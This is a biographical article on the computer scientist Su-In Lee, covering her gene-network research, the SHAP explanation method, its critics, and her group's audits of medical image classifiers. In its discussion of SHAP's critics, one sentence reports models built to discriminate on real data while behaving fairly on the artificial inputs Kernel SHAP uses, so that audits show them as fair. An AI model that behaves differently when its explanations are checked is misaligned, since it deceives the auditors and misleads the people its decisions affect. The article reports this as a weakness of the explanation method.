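# Su-In Lee: a professional biography, from computational biology at Stanford to explainable AI at the University of Washington

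## How did Su-In Lee move from electrical engineering to computational biology?

Su-In Lee is a computer scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle, where she directs the AI for bioMedical Sciences (AIMS) Lab. Her best-known work is SHAP, a method for explaining machine-learning models' predictions, which she published in 2017 with her student Scott Lundberg. She trained as an electrical engineer in Korea, and before SHAP she worked mostly on genes.

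A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn inputs into a prediction. Each input, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene, is called a feature. Some models are simple enough that a person can see how each feature affects the prediction. With a black-box model, people can see the prediction but cannot easily tell how the model reached it.

Gene expression is how active a gene is in a sample. A cell copies an active gene into RNA, so laboratories measure the RNA, usually for thousands of genes at once. In *Cure cancer from your laptop*, a 2014 talk for new students, Lee gave an example with 200 cancer patients and more than a million features for each, including expression levels, DNA and other measurements. With so many more features than patients, a model easily finds patterns that fit by chance, and much of her early research was about how to avoid that.

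### Korea and Stanford

Lee earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science in 2001 from KAIST, a Korean university of science and technology, according to Wikipedia's *Su-In Lee*. Her first research interest was cognition. For her undergraduate thesis, she built a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, to recognize handwritten digits. The work won the 2000 Samsung Humantech Paper Award, according to *Three is a magic number*, a 2024 profile from the Allen School, where she now works.

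A paper from the same year gives an idea of her research, though it may not be the work that won the prize. *Top-Down Attention Control at Feature Space for Robust Pattern Recognition* (Lee and Lee, 2000) describes an "attention" layer placed in front of an ordinary digit classifier. The layer adjusted the strength of each input until the inputs matched what a given digit should look like. If this took a large adjustment, the digit was probably the wrong guess. The method improved accuracy on handwritten digits and could identify two overlapping digits, one after the other. *Robust Recognition of Noisy and Superimposed Patterns via Selective Attention* describes a similar model of human selective attention that her co-author, Soo-Young Lee of KAIST, had developed with the cognitive scientist Michael Mozer.

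Accounts of her rank at KAIST differ. In an interview with Asia Business Daily, *[Power K-Women] Advice from the First Female Ho-Am Engineering Award Winner*, Lee said she graduated top of the Department of Electronic Engineering with nearly perfect grades. *Selected Awards & Honors*, her University of Washington lab's list of awards, includes a 2001 President of KAIST Award for the "1st runner-up for academic excellence". Both could be true if the award covered the whole university, but neither source includes that detail.

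At Stanford she joined the group of Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who works on probabilistic models, and switched from studying cognition to molecular biology. According to the Allen School, the prospect of finding cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's drew her to the field. Lee told Asia Business Daily that she struggled with English at first, and that senior white men told her "That's not how you present science" without explaining how to do it well. She also worked with Serafim Batzoglou on inferring biological processes from gene expression, and with Andrew Ng on a faster way to fit one kind of sparse model. Her early University of Washington research page, *Research*, lists both projects.

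Sources differ by a year on when Lee earned her doctorate. Her old University of Washington faculty page, *Short Bio*, gives 2008 as the year she completed the PhD and left Stanford. Her current lab biography there, *CV*, and the thesis record in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Su-In Lee* both give 2009. She may have finished in 2008 and received the degree in 2009, but none of these records confirms it. She went from Stanford to Carnegie Mellon University as a visiting assistant professor in its center for computational biology and its Machine Learning Department.

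### Models with few connections

Her Stanford papers share a technical idea, L1 regularization. A model learns by adjusting numerical weights until its output fits the data. If there are many weights and few examples, it also fits random noise in the sample. Regularization counters this by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the model's score. The L1 penalty is proportional to a weight's absolute value, while the more standard L2 penalty is proportional to its square.

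The difference matters for weights near zero. Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces its absolute value by 0.01 but its square by only 0.0003. An L2 penalty therefore has little effect on small weights and leaves many of them in place. An L1 penalty shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones, so most small weights reach zero and only a short list of features remains.

In 2006 Lee, Ganapathi and Koller, in *Efficient Structure Learning of Markov Networks using L1-Regularization*, used this to learn Markov networks. A Markov network is a map of which variables depend directly on which others, such as pixels in an image or variants in a genome. At the time researchers mostly drew such maps by hand, or let a program add connections one at a time and hope for the best. Lee and her co-authors replaced the search with one optimization problem, which is to choose the weights θ that maximize

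θ·f(D) − M log Z(θ) − β Σ|θₖ|

The first two terms measure how well the network fits M training examples. f(D) counts how often each pattern of values occurs in the data D, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The last term is the L1 penalty, and β sets its strength. A connection whose weights end at zero is removed from the map.

This problem has a single best answer in principle, but computing with every possible connection at once is infeasible. The algorithm therefore starts with few connections and adds the most promising candidates, while the penalty removes those that turn out not to help. It stops when no unused connection would improve the fit by more than β per unit of weight.

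The team tested the method on handwritten digits, Lee's old subject, and on human genetic variation, her new one. They trained a separate network for each numeral on 50 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The genetic data came from 120 people, in six sets of 614 to 1,052 markers (positions where people's DNA differs). To score a network, they gave it one of four groups of variables and measured how well it predicted the rest. L1 regularization gave better predictions than L2 or no regularization on the digits and on all six genetic sets. On artificial data, where the true connections were known, the other two methods learned many false ones.

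The algorithm was less fast and accurate in dense networks, where it had to rely on approximate calculations whose errors could keep weights from reaching zero. At the same 2006 conference, Wainwright, Lafferty and Ravikumar (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphical Model Selection Using ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, presented another L1 method, which finds each variable's neighbors separately. Three years later, Höfling and Tibshirani (2009), in *Estimation of Sparse Binary Pairwise Markov Networks using Pseudo-likelihoods*, presented an exact procedure that ran faster than Lee's.

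### Which DNA differences change gene activity?

Geneticists can often link a trait to a stretch of DNA without knowing how that DNA affects the trait. Lee's thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Understanding the Genetic Basis of Complex Traits* (2009), proposed to model gene regulation as the step in between. In this model, a difference in DNA alters how some genes control others, which in turn alters the trait.

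Her first large paper on the subject, *Identifying regulatory mechanisms using individual variation reveals key role for chromatin modification* (Lee, Pe'er and colleagues, 2006), used existing data on 112 offspring of a laboratory yeast strain and a wild vineyard strain. For each offspring, the team had the expression of 3,152 genes and the parental origin of the DNA at 581 markers. They also listed 304 regulators, genes whose products might control other genes, and analyzed the data with their program, Geronemo.

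1. It sorts the genes into 500 groups, or modules, with similar expression across the offspring.
2. For each module it builds a decision tree. At each branch it picks the marker or the regulator's expression level that best separates offspring in which the module is active from those in which it is quiet. A statistical test blocks branches that chance could explain.
3. It moves each gene to the module whose tree best predicts that gene, and lets a gene with an unusual pattern split off into a module of its own.
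4. It repeats the second and third steps until the modules settle. This left 198, and the team discarded the 33 least coherent, for a final 165.

Pooling genes helps because a signal too faint to detect in one gene may be clear across forty. Including the regulators' expression also helps because a DNA difference often acts indirectly, by changing how much of a regulator the cell makes. Geronemo explained more than half of the genetic variance for 828 genes, compared with 238 in the earlier analysis of the same data.

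The main biological finding was that a few chromatin genes seem to account for a large part of the differences in expression in these two strains. Chromatin is the packaging of DNA in the cell, and proteins that loosen or tighten it can affect many genes together. Modules with such a protein's expression among their regulators covered 971 genes, about a third of those in the study. When the team reran the program with only the 23 markers tied to chromatin proteins, these explained on average 11.93 percent of a gene's genetic variance, compared with 14.44 percent with all the markers. None of 100 random sets of 23 markers did as well.

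The evidence for individual links in the network varied. Of the 79 larger modules with a regulator acting from elsewhere in the genome, 13 had statistically significant support from other experiments and 41 had weaker support. Lee and her co-authors warned that neither genetic linkage nor correlation proves causation. For example, the program selected a signaling gene, *APG1*, as the chief regulator of a module of DNA-packaging genes, but *APG1* was probably a stand-in for two known cell-cycle regulators that control it. The team had excluded both from the analysis because their expression varied too little.

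Geronemo also tended to identify only a region of DNA, which may contain dozens of genes. A biologist would then go through the region by hand, favoring variants that change a protein or lie where the DNA has otherwise changed little during evolution. In *Learning a Prior on Regulatory Potential from eQTL Data*, Lee, Dudley and colleagues (2009) automated that judgment with a program called Lirnet, which again used an L1 penalty. Lirnet predicts a module's expression as a weighted sum of regulators, with a penalty that varies between candidates. It first fits the modules with equal penalties. It then lowers the penalty for the kinds of variant that the fitted models used most and fits again, repeating these steps until the results stop changing.

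On the same yeast data, Lirnet explained over half of the genetic variance for 1,644 genes. With equal penalties it did so for 1,457, so the learned penalties account for the smaller part of the gain over Geronemo. They were more useful for identifying causes. Lirnet linked one module of 40 genes to a region of more than 30 genes on chromosome XIV and ranked *MKT1* first. When the team deleted *MKT1* in the vineyard strain, 16 of the 40 genes were among the 5 percent whose activity rose most. A second module, which Lirnet had placed further down the same chain, became slightly less active, as predicted. Another group had identified *MKT1* at about the same time, but by human judgment.

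Across the whole network, independent data confirmed 32 of the 123 direct links that could be checked, or 26 percent, compared with 15 percent for Geronemo and 8 percent for a random model. Lee and her co-authors attributed the seemingly low rate partly to the reference data, which cover only some kinds of regulation.

These models were all interpretable. A biologist could follow Geronemo's trees branch by branch, or look up which properties of a variant Lirnet had learned to weight more heavily.

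### Posts at the University of Washington

Lee joined the University of Washington in January 2010 as an assistant professor, with a joint appointment in Computer Science & Engineering and in Genome Sciences, a department of the medical school. She still held the joint appointment in April 2016, when UW CSE (2016) announced a grant for her. She later became an associate professor in both departments, according to the University of Washington's undated page *Understanding aging through explainable machine learning*. Her university biographies do not give the dates of her promotions.

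Lee has directed the university's Computational Molecular Biology program since 2020, according to the Allen School's *Pushing the field to the next stage* (2025). She received a Paul G. Allen Career Development Professorship in 2021, and the school still listed her as the Paul G. Allen Professor in April 2025. Wikipedia dates her current title, Boeing Endowed Professor, to 2025, which would put the change after April. She held the title by February 2026, when she gave a talk announced in the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *From Model Explanations to Discovery*.

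Her full professorship is now in computer science alone. She is also an adjunct professor, a secondary affiliation, in three other departments: Genome Sciences; Electrical & Computer Engineering; and Biomedical Informatics and Medical Education. The University of Washington department page *Su-In Lee* does not give the date her Genome Sciences appointment changed from joint to adjunct.

### Gene networks and cancer before SHAP

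In Seattle, Lee moved from studying yeast to studying patients, but she still looked for a few meaningful connections among very many features. In a 2014 talk, she explained the difficulty with an example borrowed from Daniela Witten, a University of Washington biostatistician who worked with her. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they like coffee, tea and coffee shops. Liking coffee and liking tea are correlated at 0.5, although neither leads to the other, because people who like coffee shops tend to like both drinks. Genes behave the same way, so many correlations between pairs of genes arise through a third gene. To find the direct connections, a method has to consider all the variables together.

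Learning a gene network is very hard with 20,000 genes and 200 patients, so her group again pooled genes. Her doctoral student Safiye Celik led work on the "module graphical lasso", which sorts genes into modules while it learns a network with an L1 penalty. In the results Lee showed the students, working with modules recovered more of the known gene interactions and better predicted how long patients survived.

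In a related project, Lee's group looked for hubs, genes with unusually many connections in the network. With the oncologist Pamela Becker and the hematologist Anthony Blau, the group tested whether the expression of hub genes indicates which of 160 chemotherapy drugs will work against a patient's acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Lee reported that hubs were effective markers. In ovarian cancer, the group used about ten genes to predict whether a surgeon could remove the tumor completely. She told the students that this was more accurate than doctors would be, though a talk meant to attract undergraduates is weak evidence for the claim.

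By 2016 the group's projects ranged from basic biology to patient care. The grant UW CSE announced was for working out how hundreds of regulatory molecules interact along the three billion positions of the human genome. Lee was also looking for drug targets in Alzheimer's disease and for ways to match cancer patients with chemotherapy. In a project that had little to do with genes, her group was trying to predict in real time whether a patient under anesthesia was about to have trouble breathing.

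## How did her group come to SHAP, and how does it work?

Jerry Kim, an anesthesiologist at Seattle Children's Hospital, proposed the anesthesia project with Lee. She and Scott Lundberg, then her doctoral student, began by asking doctors what they needed in the operating room. Lee recalled in a University of Washington news release (2018) that the anesthesiologists told them, "We are not really satisfied with just a prediction," and wanted to know the reasons behind it as well.

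Lundberg explained the problem in an undated interview with Podcast.__init__. If a red light comes on during surgery with no explanation, the doctor has to check everything. A correct prediction can also be dangerous to act on because of how the model reached it. Doctors give certain drugs to patients they are worried about, so a model may associate a drug with high risk even though the drug lowers the risk. A doctor who took that association at face value would withhold the treatment.

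A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is easy to check for errors like this. Lee and Lundberg found that more complex models often predicted better but were black boxes. They wanted to keep the complex model and add an explanation.

### A warning with reasons

Their system, Prescience, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in October 2018. It predicts hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, which the team defined as a saturation of 92 percent or less. The 2017 preprint by Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, draws on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It estimates a patient's risk before surgery and, during surgery, the risk over the next five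 minutes.

Each warning lists the features that contributed most to it. In one example, the odds of hypoxemia were 2.4 times the normal level. The patient's high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4 and smaller factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. An anesthesiologist cannot change a patient's weight during an operation but can adjust the patient's breathing.

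To test Prescience, the team replayed recorded surgeries to five anesthesiologists, who estimated the risk of hypoxemia in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during surgery. Each doctor used Prescience for about half the cases and never saw the same case twice. The scores below give the chance that a case with hypoxemia received a higher risk estimate than a case without it, so guessing would score 0.50.

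| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The help clearly improved the doctors' predictions, but they always received the risk estimate and the reasons together, so the test could not measure how much the explanations added. The doctors would have done better still by copying Prescience's number. When they departed from it, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

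The team estimated that if doctors currently anticipate 15 percent of hypoxemia events, Prescience could raise that to 30 percent, or about 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. The university's news release described these as events that doctors could "anticipate and prevent", while the preprint claimed only that doctors might anticipate that many and that a large portion might be preventable. Lundberg and colleagues wrote that the system still needed trials during live surgery, and the release noted that it was not ready for operating rooms.

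### Dividing a prediction among its features

While working on the surgery problem, Lundberg tried an early version of LIME, a method his friend Marco Ribeiro was developing. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the black-box model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. Lundberg then noticed a connection to older work on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule divides a joint payoff among players according to how much each adds, on average, when joining the others. Other researchers had already used it to explain predictions, but Lundberg had not seen it widely applied.

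Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a complication from age and blood pressure. It predicts 10 percent with neither feature, 20 percent with age alone, 16 percent with blood pressure alone and 32 percent with both. Together, the two features raise the predicted risk by 22 percentage points, but each one's contribution depends on which is added first.

| Order | Age adds | Blood pressure adds |
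|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 points (10 to 20) | 12 points (20 to 32) |
| Blood pressure first | 16 points (16 to 32) | 6 points (10 to 16) |
| Average | 13 points | 9 points |

The averages, 13 and 9, add up to the 22-point rise. On their own the features add 10 and 6 points, so the other 6 points appear only when the model has both. The Shapley value splits those 6 points equally.

With more features, the formula for the contribution φᵢ of feature i is

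φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in that prediction when feature i is added. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example there are two orders, so each weight is one half.

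Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so "removing" a feature means averaging over the values it might have had. If the only known feature is that a patient is 70, SHAP in principle averages the model's predictions over 70-year-olds with different blood pressures. With hundreds of features, few or no other patients share all the known values. In practice, many versions of SHAP therefore keep the patient's known values and fill in the rest from other patients, even if the combination is unrealistic. This amounts to assuming that the features are independent.

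### What the 2017 paper proved

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods give explanations of the same form: a starting value plus one number for each feature. The six were LIME, two methods for neural networks (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) and three methods that already used Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one explanation of this form has all three of these properties:

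- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the features' numbers add up to the model's prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

That explanation is the Shapley value. The proof builds on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young and implies that methods that give other values, including LIME with its usual settings, lack local accuracy or consistency.

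Lundberg and Lee also found settings that make LIME's linear model produce Shapley values. The main change is to give the most weight to altered copies that keep almost all the features or almost none. This version, Kernel SHAP, works with any model and matched the accuracy of earlier sampling methods with fewer runs of the model.

They also compared SHAP with people's own explanations. In one test, 52 online participants divided $5 among three men whose team earned a dollar for each correct answer by its best player. The men got 5, 4 and 0 answers right, which gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0. In another test, 30 participants divided a sickness score between two symptoms. The most common answers were much closer to SHAP than to the alternatives. But these problems were simple enough to solve by hand, so the results are weak evidence that people will understand an explanation with hundreds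 of features.

### Making the calculation fast

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every possible set of features. Each feature is either in a set or out of it, so n features give 2ⁿ sets. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and 79 give about 6 × 10²³. The problem is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known method is fast for every model. Sampling some of the sets is quicker, but the answer varies from run to run.

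Lee's group avoided the problem for models built from decision trees, which are common in medicine and business. A tree's prediction depends only on which endpoint, or leaf, a patient reaches, and only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether the patient gets there. TreeExplainer therefore follows all the sets down the tree together instead of running the model on each one. The result is exact, and the computing time no longer doubles with each feature.

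In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) tested the faster method on data from 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, with 333 features. They estimated that general-purpose sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for basic explanations and more than three years for explanations of how pairs of features interact. With the faster method, the group could explain every prediction in a dataset and look for patterns across them, including rare but serious risk factors for death. They could also find which features were making a hospital model less accurate over time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2020, and Lundberg said that XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used programs for building tree models, include the code.

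Ian Covert, another of Lee's doctoral students, studied how such methods relate. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 methods measure a feature's influence by simulating its removal. The methods differ in how they remove features, what model behavior they explain and how they summarize each feature's influence. SHAP, for instance, usually explains a single prediction, whereas a permutation test shuffles one feature across a dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

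Covert and Lee also worked with other researchers on *FastSHAP* (2021), which trains a second model to estimate Shapley values. The training uses a version of the weighted fit behind Kernel SHAP, so nobody has to compute the true values first. Once trained, the second model explains a new prediction in a single step, orders of magnitude faster than methods that start over for each prediction. However, the explanations are estimates, and each model to be explained needs its own second model.

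### Does the answer depend on how features are removed?

SHAP is now, by one measure, among the most cited ideas in machine learning. Lee put the 2017 paper's citations at more than 50,000 in *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine*, a set of slides for the US National Academies. The slides are undated but list work from 2025. The method has also attracted many critics.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both ways of removing features cause problems. Averaging over similar patients respects the correlations in the data, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature helps predict one the model does use. It also makes the result depend on which features are on the list. Suppose the model in the example receives the same blood pressure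 reading twice, under two names. Its predictions stay the same, but age now gets 14 points and each blood pressure reading gets 4, so blood pressure's total falls from 9 to 8 even though the duplicate added no information.

Filling in values from other patients avoids giving credit to unused features. But it can create impossible patients, such as one whose body mass index does not match their height and weight, and the model was never trained to make predictions for them. Kumar and colleagues pointed to work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved fairly on these artificial cases, so Kernel SHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

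Lee's group replied to the wider dispute a few months later in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which argued that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the model used the application, so a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may want credit to spread to correlated genes, because the model may have picked one of several almost at random.

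This advice is useful, but giving it concedes part of the criticism. The 2017 proof gives a unique answer only after someone has decided what removing a feature means, and different decisions give different answers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which features irrelevant to a prediction get a nonzero value while relevant ones get zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces such errors to the usual definition of SHAP scores and proposes corrected scores that keep Shapley's rule for dividing the payoff.

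SHAP values can vary even when their definition is fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies three sources of variation: which sets of features the program samples, which people it uses to fill in missing values, and random differences between training runs of the model. By default, TreeExplainer avoids the first two because it calculates exact values from counts stored in the trees during training, but retraining the model can still change its explanations.

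### Does SHAP answer the questions people ask?

A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when raising it would lower the prediction, though people often assume the opposite. Kumar and colleagues gave the example of a model with one feature, x, that predicts 2 − (x − 1)². The average prediction is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets 2, so the feature's SHAP value is +2. But 2 is the highest possible prediction, so any change to x would lower it.

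Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose numbers add up to the difference from an average prediction and which treats features separately when the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using these numbers alone to infer how the prediction would respond to a small change in a feature is not guaranteed to beat random guessing, because the numbers depend partly on how the model treats people very different from the one in question. A person can have the same SHAP values under two models that respond to a small change in opposite ways.

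The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple models such as linear ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend starting with a precise question and then running the model many times with the feature changed.

Lundberg accepts part of this criticism. In the podcast interview, he said that SHAP shows which features moved a prediction away from the average, and that someone who wants to know how to improve a credit score is asking a different question. That answers the complaint about advice to applicants, but it does not fully answer another of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Lundberg described finding such false clues as one use of explanation methods. A SHAP value can suggest where to look, but confirming that the model relies on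 the watermark requires a direct test, such as removing it and running the model again.

### Would a simpler model be better?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that many black boxes are unnecessary. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she describes trying to predict failures in New York City's power grid. Her black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could spot mistakes in the models and the data, and the predictions became more accurate than the black boxes' had been. Rudin and her collaborators have since proved that, under general conditions, noise in the data lets simple models perform as well as complex ones. She argues that this applies to many loan, criminal justice and health care problems.

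Lee's slides present the opposite view: "Simple models often lead to lower performance." Her group found some evidence for this in the TreeExplainer study, where complex tree models beat linear models on all three medical datasets. In a simulation where only age and body mass index affected the outcome, a linear model also began to give weight to irrelevant features once the true relationship was curved. A model that is easy to read can therefore still misrepresent the data.

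Generalized additive models are also simple, and Lundberg himself recommended considering them. They fit a separate curve for each feature and add the curves up, so they can follow curved relationships and need no separate explanation. Beating a linear model therefore does not show that a black box is necessary. The need for one probably depends on the dataset.

Rudin raises a further problem that affects SHAP even when its numbers are exact. Many different models may fit the same data equally well, and a feature that matters in one may not matter in another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of one consequence. If two features are strongly correlated, and equally good models rely on one or the other, no ranking of the two can be faithful to each model and also stay the same when someone retrains the model. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave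 the two features unranked.

Lundberg responds to such concerns by saying that SHAP explains a model, not the world, and cannot replace research into causes. Explaining the model may be enough for a bank checking its own, but the limit is more serious for Lee's work in biology, where many genes are strongly correlated and the aim is to find the ones that drive a disease.

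## What has she found by applying explanation to medical AI and disease?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, two of Lee's students who were training as both doctors and computer scientists, suspected that the networks were detecting something else. With Lee, they carried out a model audit, which goes beyond measuring a finished model's accuracy to examine what it bases its predictions on.

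### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The training data made them suspicious. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the earlier groups had collected them from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, then predicts the diagnosis. A pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease is called a shortcut.

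In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own networks as six earlier papers had. They used one dataset that followed the earlier papers' approach and another that seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because all its images came from one region of Spain.

| Dataset | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
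|---|---|---|
| First | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| Second | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

The networks did well on new images from the dataset they had trained on. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when the team tested them on the second. To the team's surprise, networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on outside data.

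DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes. Complex networks might be more prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler models had the same problem. X-rays chosen for publication might also show the disease more clearly than ordinary hospital X-rays. The team therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

To find the shortcuts, the team first used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

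The team then trained another type of neural network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders.

The team then edited X-rays to test what these methods suggested. In one test, they swapped the side markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. When the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison, only four had a larger effect on the first image and none did on the second. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

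Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, a network can learn to recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray, which will improve its predictions at both the original hospital and a new one if more men than women have COVID-19 at each. Good results at a second hospital therefore don't prove that a model detects the disease. The team concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, since half of it disappeared on outside data and shortcuts probably explained some of the rest.

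Lee has described the result more broadly than the paper does. In a 2025 interview with UW News, she said that "hundreds of these models were wrong". The study tested only networks that the team had trained itself, following six papers. Lee's slides for the US National Academies are closer to what the study tested, referring to six published papers and "hundreds of related models". The larger number is still an extrapolation, though a plausible one for models trained on similar data.

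According to the slides, explainable AI also helped stop the field from moving in the wrong direction. Other researchers agree that the problem was serious. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic. But DeGrave told the Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. The audit therefore probably prevented little direct harm to patients and was mainly valuable as a warning about training data.

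Later work suggests that careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of these was BIMCV, the source of the COVID-19 images in Lee's second dataset. Her team had paired those images with X-rays from a different collection, taken over a different period, which may explain why the team's networks still relied on shortcuts.

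### Skin cancer

A saliency map can show that a model used a letter in the corner of an X-ray. It is less useful for a mole, because the color, texture and pigment pattern are all in the same place, and highlighting the mole does not show which of them mattered. A change in lighting is even harder to detect this way, because it affects the whole image.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images, which are altered just enough to change a model's prediction. If a classifier stops calling a mole malignant when its pigment is lightened, the classifier was probably using the dark pigment. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study online in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* and featured it on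 a cover in 2025.

The team audited five systems on their ability to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it:

- **DeepDerm**, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier whose creators had reported "dermatologist-level" performance
- **ModelDerm**, the 2018 version of another academic classifier
- **Scanoma** and **Smart Skin Cancer Detection**, two smartphone apps
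- **SIIM-ISIC**, the team's simplified re-creation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

Some images were ordinary photographs, and others were dermoscopic, meaning a doctor took them through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The audit had four steps.

1. For each classifier and each type of image, the team trained a generative model to produce two altered versions of a picture, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. The training discouraged changes that had no effect on the prediction.
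2. The team discarded pairs that failed to produce the intended predictions or contained visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in a randomized, blinded comparison. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
4. The team counted how often each difference appeared, and whether it was more common in the benign or the malignant versions.

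Darker pigment in the growth was the most common difference for all five systems. They usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Only ModelDerm did the opposite, on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Many systems also responded to other signs dermatologists use, such as several colors in one growth or a bluish-white film over it.

Features outside the growth also influenced the systems, including brown spots, hair, skin texture and the pinkness of the surrounding skin. Some of these may be informative. Brown spots, for instance, can indicate age or past sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. But brown spots made some systems predict cancer and others predict a harmless growth.

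Such associations are hard to explain, as the example of hair shows. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist who led the study with Lee, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might have trained on many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. That could explain some results on ordinary photographs, but in dermoscopic images the systems usually associated hair with harmless growths.

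The team could not edit most features individually to confirm their effects, but it could edit pinkness. It shifted the color of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the new predictions. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the counterfactuals had indicated. A change in lighting or camera settings could therefore alter a diagnosis.

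In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin pushed predictions toward cancer. The effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on light skin. The counterfactuals could not separate skin tone from lighting, but relying on either could make a system less reliable for people with dark skin. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that the counts are only a rough guide to a feature's importance. A dermatologist may miss a subtle change that greatly affects a prediction, and some patterns a classifier uses may have no medical name.

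Lee's group audited five systems, only two of which were apps, although she told UW News that they were systems "that you can easily get through an app store". Her statement that the results were often inaccurate is better supported, since none of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 images from Stanford clinics, the only test set known not to overlap with any system's training data.

### Labeling images with medical concepts

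In the skin audit, dermatologists had to describe thousands of images by hand. MONET, which Lee's lab and its collaborators published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, automates part of that work by labeling images with concepts that doctors recognize.

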